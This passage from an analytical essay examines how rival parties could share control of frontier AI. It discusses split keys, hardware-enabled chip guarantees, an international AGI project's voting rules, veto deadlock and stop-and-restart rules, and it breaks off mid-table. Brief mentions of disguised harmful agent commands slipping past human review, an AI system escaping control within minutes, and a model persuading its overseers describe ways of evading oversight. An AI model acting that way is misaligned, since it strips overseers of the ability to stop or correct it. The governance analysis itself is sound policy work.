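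The second person may also not check requests carefully. Anthropic's employees review many of the commands its coding agents want to run, but the company admits that this review seems weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Almost every command is harmless, so reviewers stop being careful. Someone who approves access requests all day may well become careless too.

These practices are also largely voluntary. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect security to remain uneven across the industry if companies regulate themselves.

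### Two officers and a coded lock

The United States has long applied a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another centre normally has to do the same.

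Requiring two people to act together does little good if someone else has the weapon. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. A crew with one of these weapons still needs a code held by someone else to use it. Later versions of the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

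An enclave would protect a model's weights much as a lock protects a bomb, by letting a party hold the model without being free to use it. But weights, unlike a bomb, can be copied. If an enclave fails once and a thief copies the weights, that copy will keep working after the developer repairs the fault.

People also tend to work around locks, as Norman described with propped-open doors. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force for years set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros so that they wouldn't slow down a launch. The Air Force has denied it. The two-person rule restrains only the people who carry out an order. The president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

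### The safe that would not open

The key ceremonies for the internet's root zone are a civilian example that involves outsiders. The domain name system is the internet's address book, and the root zone is its top level. A master key certifies the keys that sign the root zone, so computers can detect forged entries. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, normally holds a ceremony every three months where people gather to use the master key.

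The master key is stored in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, which ICANN keeps in safes in California and Virginia. Vumetric's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) describes participants passing fingerprint and retinal scans before using smart cards to activate a module. Normally, at least three volunteers from outside ICANN must take part, and they carry the keys to the safe-deposit boxes that hold the cards. This arrangement divides permission to use the master key, which stays whole inside the module.

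On 11 February 2020, the day before a signing ceremony, staff in California tried to replace the lock on a safe. The electronics accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. *Root KSK Updates*, by Davies, describes how workers drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered the lock's defences against drilling. The ceremony took place four days late, but the delay did no harm because the signatures were for April to June and ICANN had a second site in reserve. A calculation based on how often the volunteers are unavailable would have missed this failure, since they all depended on the same safe.

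When the next ceremony was due in April, the pandemic was keeping all the volunteers at home. Without a ceremony, computers that check the root zone's signatures would have begun rejecting it in July, according to Domain Incite. Four volunteers therefore sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who acted for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*). The staff also produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, The Register (2020) reports.

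This was a sensible decision, and ICANN announced it beforehand and streamed the ceremony live. But for one day, insiders held the keys that were meant to give outsiders a check on them. Davies had acknowledged a few weeks earlier that the facilities could operate without the minimum number of volunteers, and that nobody had clearly defined when this was allowed. Holders who trust each other can settle such a question by email, but rivals would need to agree on the emergency rule in advance, because whoever can declare an emergency can bypass the k-of-n rule.

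### When the holders are rivals

Two employees who approve each other's requests still answer to the same boss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers adopt controls that restrict even the chief executive. The company says it can't commit on its own to meeting its industry-wide recommendations. Such a control would be much harder to override if parties outside the company held some of the keys.

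Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor missiles stationed in England from 1958 to 1963. A British officer's key started the launch, an American officer's key armed the warhead, and neither officer could order the other to turn his key. States could similarly divide the key that decrypts a model's weights.

Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", though he warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse the group. Rivals may refuse to use their keys in order to bargain, whereas colleagues are usually unavailable by accident, so the 10% unavailability rate in the table could be far too low for rivals.

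Rivals can also cheat when they combine their shares. Suppose the first holder reveals its share, 10, and the second, whose share is 2, claims it is 4. The first calculates a slope of 5 and the wrong secret, 5. The second now knows both true shares and privately works out the true secret, 7. Cryptographers have developed schemes that let holders check each share against information published when the key was made.

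Rival AI companies should hold shares of the key that signs instructions to the system, and parties with less use for the model's weights should hold the key that unlocks them. If three AI companies held shares of the key to a competitor's weights, they could conspire to unlock them and each take a valuable copy. With shares of the signing key, they could conspire to approve a bad instruction, but they wouldn't get the model.

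Separate organisations are probably harder to corrupt together, but one spy could still deceive people at several of them. RAND notes that a spy can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target's beliefs. A regulator's employee might hand over a share of the key to someone who seemed to want more openness, and a developer's employee might do the same for someone who seemed to want more secrecy. Neither would need to know about the other or realise they were helping the same spy.

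Someone also has to create the key, and in Shamir's scheme that person sees all of it. Rivals can avoid this by creating the key together. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), several sites fitted a model of lymphoma patients' survival without revealing their individual contributions. Each site helped build a joint key but kept its own share, and every site had to help decrypt each result. The answers matched those from an ordinary calculation to within two trillionths. Running a large AI model on encrypted data this way would take vastly more computing than running it normally.

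Holding a key can also give the wrong party control over evidence of misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an arrangement in which a bank can keep the records used to detect misuse under its own encryption keys. Alerts go to the bank, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This protects the bank's customers, but if the bank's own managers were misusing the model, only the bank would be alerted.

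The hardest problem is that the developer had the weights before anyone divided the key. It can encrypt one copy in front of witnesses and keep another. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such a tool might assure the other holders that the hospital is using the version they signed, but it can't show that the developer has deleted every other copy. To check that, they would have to watch the computers that could run a second copy.

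## How could several states share control of computing power?

States that distrust each other may find it easier to share control of chips than of a model's weights, because chips, unlike weights, can't be copied without a factory. A developer that has secretly kept a second copy of a model still needs chips to run it. Training a leading model also takes huge numbers of chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs many of the best, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. No state has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips within its borders (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

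Several states can therefore already hold up the supply of new chips, but they have much less control over chips already sold. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal to extend control past the sale by building it into the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) was an early statement of the idea.

### A second processor in a sealed box

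Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the fullest technical account in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". In the version they favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check the work without relying on the AI chip's reports. If the work follows the agreed rules, the guarantee processor signs a certificate, which the chip's owner can show to another state without revealing the model or its training data.

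A rule might limit how many arithmetic operations may go into training one model. Thousands of chips work on the model together, so each chip's guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip that contributed to its result and how many operations each one did. If chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, B reports a total of 3,000. A running total would count A's 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000. The list shows that 2,000 of B's 3,000 operations came from A, so A's processor records 3,000.

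A developer might try to evade a limit on training runs by splitting one large run into several small ones and feeding each run's results into the next as if they were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the system hold it back for some months. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations per run and the delay were three months, a developer that wanted to reach ten times the limit would spend more than two years waiting.

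The enclosure stops the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor. If states only want proof of what a chip has done, the enclosure just has to show inspectors whether anyone has opened it. If the device must enforce rules against its owner's wishes, it has to disable the chip before the owner can get in. A conductive mesh in the walls could detect a break and trigger a voltage surge that burns out the chip.

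Physical security is probably the weakest part of the design, because it is less mature than cryptography. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices had the top rating under the main American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear whether they could withstand an attack by a state.

States also have to trust whoever designs the device. If they can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, with the chip locking if the two disagree. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. A bloc would then have to get past the other's part to exploit a back door in its own. The second set of parts might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. Engineers in both blocs could still make the same honest mistake, as Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests,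 but they are unlikely to plant the same back door.

### Who can change the rules

A rule might prevent chips from training a model above a certain size unless the model has passed safety tests. Such rules will need to change as AI does. The guarantee processor therefore stores a list of the n parties allowed to sign updates and installs an update only if k of them have signed. Petrie and Aarne would let k vary, so that a major change needs more signatures than a small adjustment.

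An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, k. The group needs this power in case a state joins, breaks up or loses its key, but a faction could use it to take over. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three states could sign an update that removes the other two. The group could require more signatures to change the list than to make an ordinary update. But if all five must sign, a state that cheats can block its own removal.

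Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on a veto. Without one, a hostile majority could pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country. Their basic design therefore requires every signer to approve a rule change and keeps the number of signers small. Smaller states could act together as one signer.

Owners might avoid a stricter rule by not installing the update that contains it. To prevent this, each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a device without a current update would lock. A single state could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules.

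The extension creates its own loophole. After everyone has agreed to a stricter rule, a group of signers large enough to grant an extension could secretly keep the old rule in force for some of their own data centres. Devices could report which version they are running, but a government could claim that the chips in those data centres had been lost in transit.

### Proof or enforcement

States could use this hardware in two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips will still run anything, and the devices only produce proof that a state has stayed within the agreed limits. Each state must keep providing this proof. If one stops, the others retaliate by means other than the hardware, probably including ignoring the limits too.

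In the other, the devices enforce the rules automatically. A government that changes its mind has to defeat the enclosures or manufacture unrestricted chips, and either would probably give other states time to react. But somebody must write a program that recognises a dangerous computation, and often the danger lies in what people do with the result, which a chip can't detect. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest combining automatic bans on a few especially dangerous kinds of training with shared test results for other powerful models.

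An agreement based on proof could collapse overnight, because every state would have unrestricted chips ready for a race. An agreement based on enforcement could instead stop binding just one state, if that state found a flaw that let it remove the restrictions on its own chips and then vetoed any change that would free its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie think the fear of this could be enough to keep important states from joining.

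### When would breaking the agreement pay?

Critics of AI treaties argue that the temptation to cheat is too strong for them to last. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model of two rival blocs. Each bloc gets 1 if both keep the agreement. If either breaks it, both race to build more powerful AI. The winner of the race gets w and the loser gets 0, but there is a chance p that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The bloc that breaks the agreement first wins with probability q, provided there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth w × (1 − p) × q on average, and neither bloc gains from doing it as long as

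w × (1 − p) × q < 1

In the paper's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the agreement holds as long as q is below 74%. If the other bloc would detect cheating quickly and respond, q should be close to 50%, well below that limit.

They think agreements based on proof would probably be more stable than automatic enforcement. In the model, a bloc that has been cheated can respond at once because its chips are unrestricted, so the cheat gains little. Under automatic enforcement, that bloc would first have to free its own chips.

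The 10% comes partly from a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, who gave a median estimate of at least 5% for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. But the model depends on what political leaders believe, and leaders may not share the researchers' fears.

The value of winning is even less certain, and the result depends heavily on it. If winning is worth 2, q must be below 56%. If winning is worth 2.5, q must be below 44%, so breaking the agreement is advantageous even without a head start.

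The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it probably is. Most governments would rather fall behind a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the limit on q drops from 74% to 61%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a more realistic value would make cheating more tempting, but they expect their general conclusion to still hold.

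Even if the numbers are right, they show only that an existing agreement could last. In the same model, a bloc gains nothing by holding back while the other bloc races, so a race can be just as stable as an agreement.

### Limits on the rule-makers

Governments that control the world's AI chips could use them for purposes other than safety. Proof-based agreements add little to this danger, because the owner of a chip always knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse. For automatic enforcement, Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards:

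- The devices would go only on specialised AI chips, never on phones or personal computers.
- Small clusters of chips could run anything, whatever the current rules. Aarne and Petrie compare this minimum to a bill of rights.
- Once the authorities had approved a model as safe to run, that permission could be permanent.
- If chips needed a licence to operate, a licence from any one of several major states would be enough.

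The third safeguard would let the hospital's model keep working if the states disagreed about the next update. But nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw in permanent permissions. The licensing rule would require all states to agree before shutting down anyone's chips. This would protect a country from being singled out, but it would also let one state shield a dangerous project.

### How far the hardware has got

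No complete system exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide system for pausing AI development, describes flexHEGs as "conceptual". Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, a much simpler task than checking all its data.

The report called for hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. That deadline looks difficult to meet on the report's own estimates. Adding the guarantee processor to new chip designs might take one to four years, and the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones at the frontier. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the changeover would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033.

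Adding parts to existing chips would be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which already handles traffic between groups of chips and can be replaced with one from another manufacturer. They outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, which is small by the industry's standards. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also calls for a publicly backed programme, partly on the grounds that better verification would make chips easier to export.

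Even with good hardware, an international body would have to oversee chip factories and keep track of existing chips that lack the devices. It would also have to revise its thresholds, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute.

### Nine founders and one majority

States could instead build the most powerful AI together and ban large training runs elsewhere. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a project. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. They are still worth examining because most proposals on this scale don't specify details such as voting shares.

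The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply chain. China could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and half its data centres would be in the United States.

Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders together hold 15%. Another 10% is for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked members. The remaining 23% is for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

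Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them on its own. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States can block a major decision on its own, because everyone else has only 48% of the votes. Any four of the other founders can also block one, because only five founders would be left to agree.

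The weights would be encrypted, with a part held by each founder, and unlocking them would take six founders. This table assumes that all the equity carries votes and that everyone votes:

| Decision | What it needs | Can the US act alone? | Can the US block alone? | Can other founders block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Over half the votes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Major | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | No | Yes | Any four |
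| Unlocking the weights | Six founders | No | No | Any four |

The last row looks like an oversight. Releasing a model's weights is a major decision, so the United States formally has a veto. But any six founders can use the key, so six of the other eight could unlock the weights without American consent. They might also be able to run the model, since half of the project's compute would be outside the United States.

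Unequal key shares would fix this. Suppose the United States held four of twelve shares, the other eight founders held one each, and using the key required nine. The other founders could not use the key without the United States, and the United States would still need five of them. Using the key would then require the same founder vote as a major decision, with an American veto added.

A split key alone would not achieve Forethought's aim of stopping the United States from seizing the project after it has produced AGI. By then the model would presumably already be unlocked and running in American data centres.

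### What the published text leaves open

Forethought doesn't say exactly which equity counts when the project calculates two-thirds of the votes. This matters because the United States would meet the requirement alone if no more than 78% of the equity carried votes.

| Equity that counts | American share of votes | Extra needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7% of all equity |
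| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 58% | 8% of all equity |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies buy it all | 68% | None |
| Founders' equity only | 78% | None |

If all the equity counts, the founders together hold 67%, barely over two-thirds. A single founder with an eighth of the 15% could therefore vote down a major decision that had no support from other countries. If companies bought all the equity for sale and it didn't count, the voting test would no longer restrain the United States, and only the requirement for six founders would.

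The draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out that requirement and sets only a two-thirds voting threshold. The United States could get the 14.7% it needs from countries that bought equity and ignore the other founders. If companies bought all the equity for sale, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The draft also leaves out the split key and the kill switches.

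In the main proposal, leaders of all the founding countries would have "access" to kill switches, but Forethought doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone or whether a switch would work on data centres in other countries. If any leader could shut down everything, New Zealand's prime minister could halt the whole project. If all the leaders had to agree, the American president could block a shutdown, so the switches would fail in their purpose of guarding against an American takeover.

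A switch inside the United States would also have to keep working after American troops occupied the building, which would require something like flexHEG's tamper-resistant enclosures.

The founders are close allies, which should make agreement easier but also makes them less effective as rival overseers, especially on behalf of countries outside the group. Forethought admits that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

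### How Intelsat shared power

The model for this project is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone but wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

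Votes depended on expected use of the system, measured mostly by international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support for these decisions.

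To prevent deadlock, the extra vote requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply those votes by themselves, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped American votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself. Competition from other satellites and from fibre-optic cables later weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

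Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead may accept limits on its power and later give up its majority. But the United States still needed its partners, because a satellite was of little use without ground stations in other countries. Forethought's draft treaty also provides for a renegotiation, within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might control AI that could replace much of what its partners had contributed, which would leave them with less to bargain with.

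### Where things stood in late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI by late 2026, but neither had given the other any control over its compute. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to handle AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November.

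The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed about regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

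The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026). An incident channel lets states warn each other, but not inspect or stop each other's computers.

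On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. Chinese companies couldn't import advanced chips but had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. The rule aims to close this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that an exporter now needs an American licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. It applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading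 the work over several sites.

The rule applies worldwide and covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Operators that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule also formally repealed a 2025 control on exporting certain model weights, which the government had already stopped enforcing.

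The US government alone decides who gets these licences. A data centre in Singapore may need one, but Singapore's government doesn't have to approve it and can't overrule a refusal. American control over chips is still incomplete, since the Netherlands, Japan and others could withhold equipment that chipmakers need, and China can develop its own chips. The rule also governs mainly who may use the chips, whereas flexHEG could govern what the chips are used for.

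The stronger this position is, the less the United States has to gain from sharing control. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race and a 10% chance of catastrophe would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from an equal agreement. The leader would sign an equal agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%; otherwise, its rival would have to offer concessions. If the chip rule slows Chinese AI as intended, China will have to offer larger concessions.

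## When do several overseers end in deadlock?

Every major state would probably insist on a veto over the rules for its chips, and a company, a regulator or a hospital might want one too. Each veto protects its holder, but together they can stop a group from changing an arrangement that none of its members likes. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) set out a theory of when this happens. He defined a veto player as any person or group that must agree before the status quo can change.

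### Three overseers and a waiting period

Suppose a developer, a regulator and an independent evaluator must all agree on how long to wait before anyone uses a new, stronger model. At present there is no wait. The developer wants 20 days, the regulator 60 and the evaluator 90, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal.

The developer's ideal wait is 20 days, so it considers a 40-day wait as bad as no wait and will reject anything longer than 40 days. The regulator would accept up to 120 days and the evaluator up to 180, but only waits of up to 40 days can pass. The limit would fall to 10 days if the developer's ideal were 5, and no waiting period could pass if the developer preferred not to wait.

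The choice within that range depends on who proposes it. If the developer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 20 days, and the others will accept because 20 is better than nothing. If the regulator or the evaluator makes the offer, it will propose 40, or 39 to be sure the developer accepts. Tsebelis argues that this advantage gives the American Congress more influence over legislation than the president, who can only accept or reject the bill Congress sends.

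The number of vetoes matters less than how far apart their holders' preferences are. The regulator's veto makes no difference, because any change that suits both the developer and the evaluator will also suit someone whose ideal lies between theirs. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Ten more overseers who wanted between 20 and 90 days would not rule out any more changes, but one who wanted zero would block every change.

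Once the group has adopted a 40-day wait, it can't change the rule, because the developer will veto anything longer and the other two will veto anything shorter. The same is true of any wait between 20 and 90 days, so a rule that suited last year's models could stay in place long after it stopped making sense, unless the overseers changed their minds.

If two votes out of three were enough, the regulator and the evaluator could approve any delay of up to 120 days. European governments made a similar change in the Single European Act of 1987, which let them make many decisions by a large majority instead of unanimously. Hundreds of proposals followed, and the governments completed the single market within five years.

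### Who gains when nobody agrees

Tsebelis doesn't regard stability as good or bad in itself, because its value depends on whether the status quo is good. For an AI system, the status quo is whatever happens while the overseers argue. Deadlock is therefore riskier if the system runs until all the overseers agree to stop it than if it stays off until enough of them agree to start it.

Suppose the three overseers start from a ban, so that nobody may use the new model until they all agree on how long to wait. The developer would now accept 90 days, since that is better than never using the model. An evaluator who makes the offer can therefore get 90 days instead of 40, although nobody's preferences have changed. The evaluator can also be patient, because the developer loses a day of business for every day they argue.

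International sanctions on Iran illustrate both defaults. The UN Security Council lifted the sanctions after a nuclear deal in 2015. Negotiators thought a permanent member might veto any attempt to restore them, so they reversed the default. If a party to the deal complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in 2025.

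The experts who monitored the restored sanctions had an ordinary mandate, which would end unless the Council renewed it. In September 2026, eleven members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions stayed in force, but the experts lost their authority to monitor them.

### One can stop, several must restart

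Under an asymmetric rule, any one overseer can halt the system, but several must agree before it runs again. This is meant to make stops quick and restarts careful. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a version for a hypothetical American government project to build AGI. Even a junior engineer could halt a training run by telling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model and so could not be persuaded by it. The engineer would have to justify the halt to the safety teams within an hour. A credible threat would be referred to the project's board within several more hours, and resuming the run would require a supermajority of the board.

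Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production lines pull a cord to stop the line. But those workers all want to build cars, while rival overseers may want the AI system to stay stopped.

Some stops will result from honest mistakes, but an overseer can also threaten a stop to extract concessions. If a day offline costs a developer $1 million and the vote to restart takes ten days, the overseer could demand up to $10 million in money or favours. The UN Security Council has had disputes of this kind. By August 2026, an argument about Iran sanctions had delayed agreement on who would lead the Council's committees that year by a record eight months, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). Security Council Report's *The Veto* notes that permanent members sometimes use their vetoes to promote a single issue.

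An overseer could also stop the system again as soon as the others had restarted it. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that a saboteur could do this while pretending to be concerned about safety. One alternative is to let staff request a pause that others must quickly review, but even a quick review might take too long if an AI system could escape control within minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore leans towards immediate stops, with senior approval required for any that last more than an hour.

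Limiting how often each overseer can stop the system would limit the damage. Suppose each of five overseers may stop it once a quarter, for three days, after which it restarts unless three of them vote to keep it off. One obstructive overseer could then keep the system off about 3% of the time, and all five acting in turn could keep it off 16% of the time. But because the system restarts by default, an overseer who has found a real danger has only three days to convince two others to keep it off.

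### The veto in the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

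Baruch argued that there would be no time for a long discussion. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

This was a change of position for the United States. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) explains that American officials had wanted a veto in the UN Charter because they would not let others order American troops into action. The officials and scientists who had drafted an earlier version of the plan all opposed adding punishments. They accepted that their version would give only a warning of cheating, but thought absolute security was impossible.

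The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) wrote in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, even agreed that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote. But the vote changed little, because the plan needed a treaty that the Soviet Union could refuse to sign. Without a treaty, the Americans kept their bombs while the Soviets continued to develop their own. The talks ended in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet test.

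The veto was only one cause of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and, as Wu describes, never agreed on when the Americans would destroy their bombs. Soviet records in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, Wu thinks Baruch may have lost a chance to bargain by refusing to compromise on the veto.

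Baruch's principle that nobody should be able to veto their own punishment is a good one, and proposals for shared control of chips also need a way to stop a cheating state from doing so. The principle is easier to apply to a company than to a great power. A regulator can fine a developer that had no vote, but punishing the Soviet Union might have meant war under any voting rule.

### Eighty years of Security Council vetoes

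The Soviet Union and the other four permanent members kept their vetoes. By April 2026 they had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals, since two or more members sometimes vetoed the same one, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026).

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of which since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
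| Britain | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Fifty-one of the Soviet vetoes kept countries out of the UN. That deadlock eased in 1955, when the rival blocs let in 16 countries as a package. Each side had been blocking the other's candidates, and neither would admit them separately.

These figures are a poor measure of the harm. They leave out proposals that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain, and they include some proposals that deserved to fail. They also don't show how the great powers would have behaved without a veto. The United States might never have joined, and an organisation that could outvote it might have been unable to make it comply.

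Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto. Every member state has a vote in the Assembly and none has a veto, but it can only debate the Council's vetoes, not override them. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported that when the Assembly discussed the Iran vote in October 2026, China defended its decision and the Assembly's president said such debates "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council. Making AI overseers explain their vetoes in public would take little effort and might deter the least defensible ones, but a determined overseer would probably give its reasons and keep vetoing.

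### The drug that stayed off the market

A veto can also prevent a disaster. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. By law, its application would take effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the agency, thought the safety evidence was too weak and asked for more. Each time Merrell resubmitted the application, the 60 days restarted, and Kelsey again found it inadequate.

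Kelsey was still refusing to approve thalidomide in November 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States. Her veto blocked sales there, but it didn't cover the samples Merrell had given to doctors in supposed trials.

Kelsey blocked the drug because the company had not shown that it was safe. She had no evidence of birth defects when she first objected. An overseer of a new AI model would often have no stronger grounds for objecting. Drugs could then go on sale unless the agency objected, so she had to object repeatedly, much as an obstructive overseer would. In 1962 Congress reversed this default, and new drugs now stay off the market until the agency approves them. The drawback is that patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to be good.

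### Why one controller might do better

The asymmetric rule works well only when stopping is safe. Suppose that at three in the morning, attackers are using a flaw in the hospital's model to alter patients' records. Engineers have a repair, but three of five signatories must approve it before it can be installed. Until they do, the hospital must either turn off a system its doctors depend on or let the attack continue. If each signatory has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance of getting at least three signatures in that time is also 50%, and the chance of getting all five is only 3%. A single controller with someone always on duty could install the repair at once.

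One controller can also follow a consistent policy, which a committee may be unable to do even if each member is consistent. Suppose three overseers rank three options for a new model:

| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Restrict | Withhold |
| B | Restrict | Withhold | Release |
| C | Withhold | Release | Restrict |

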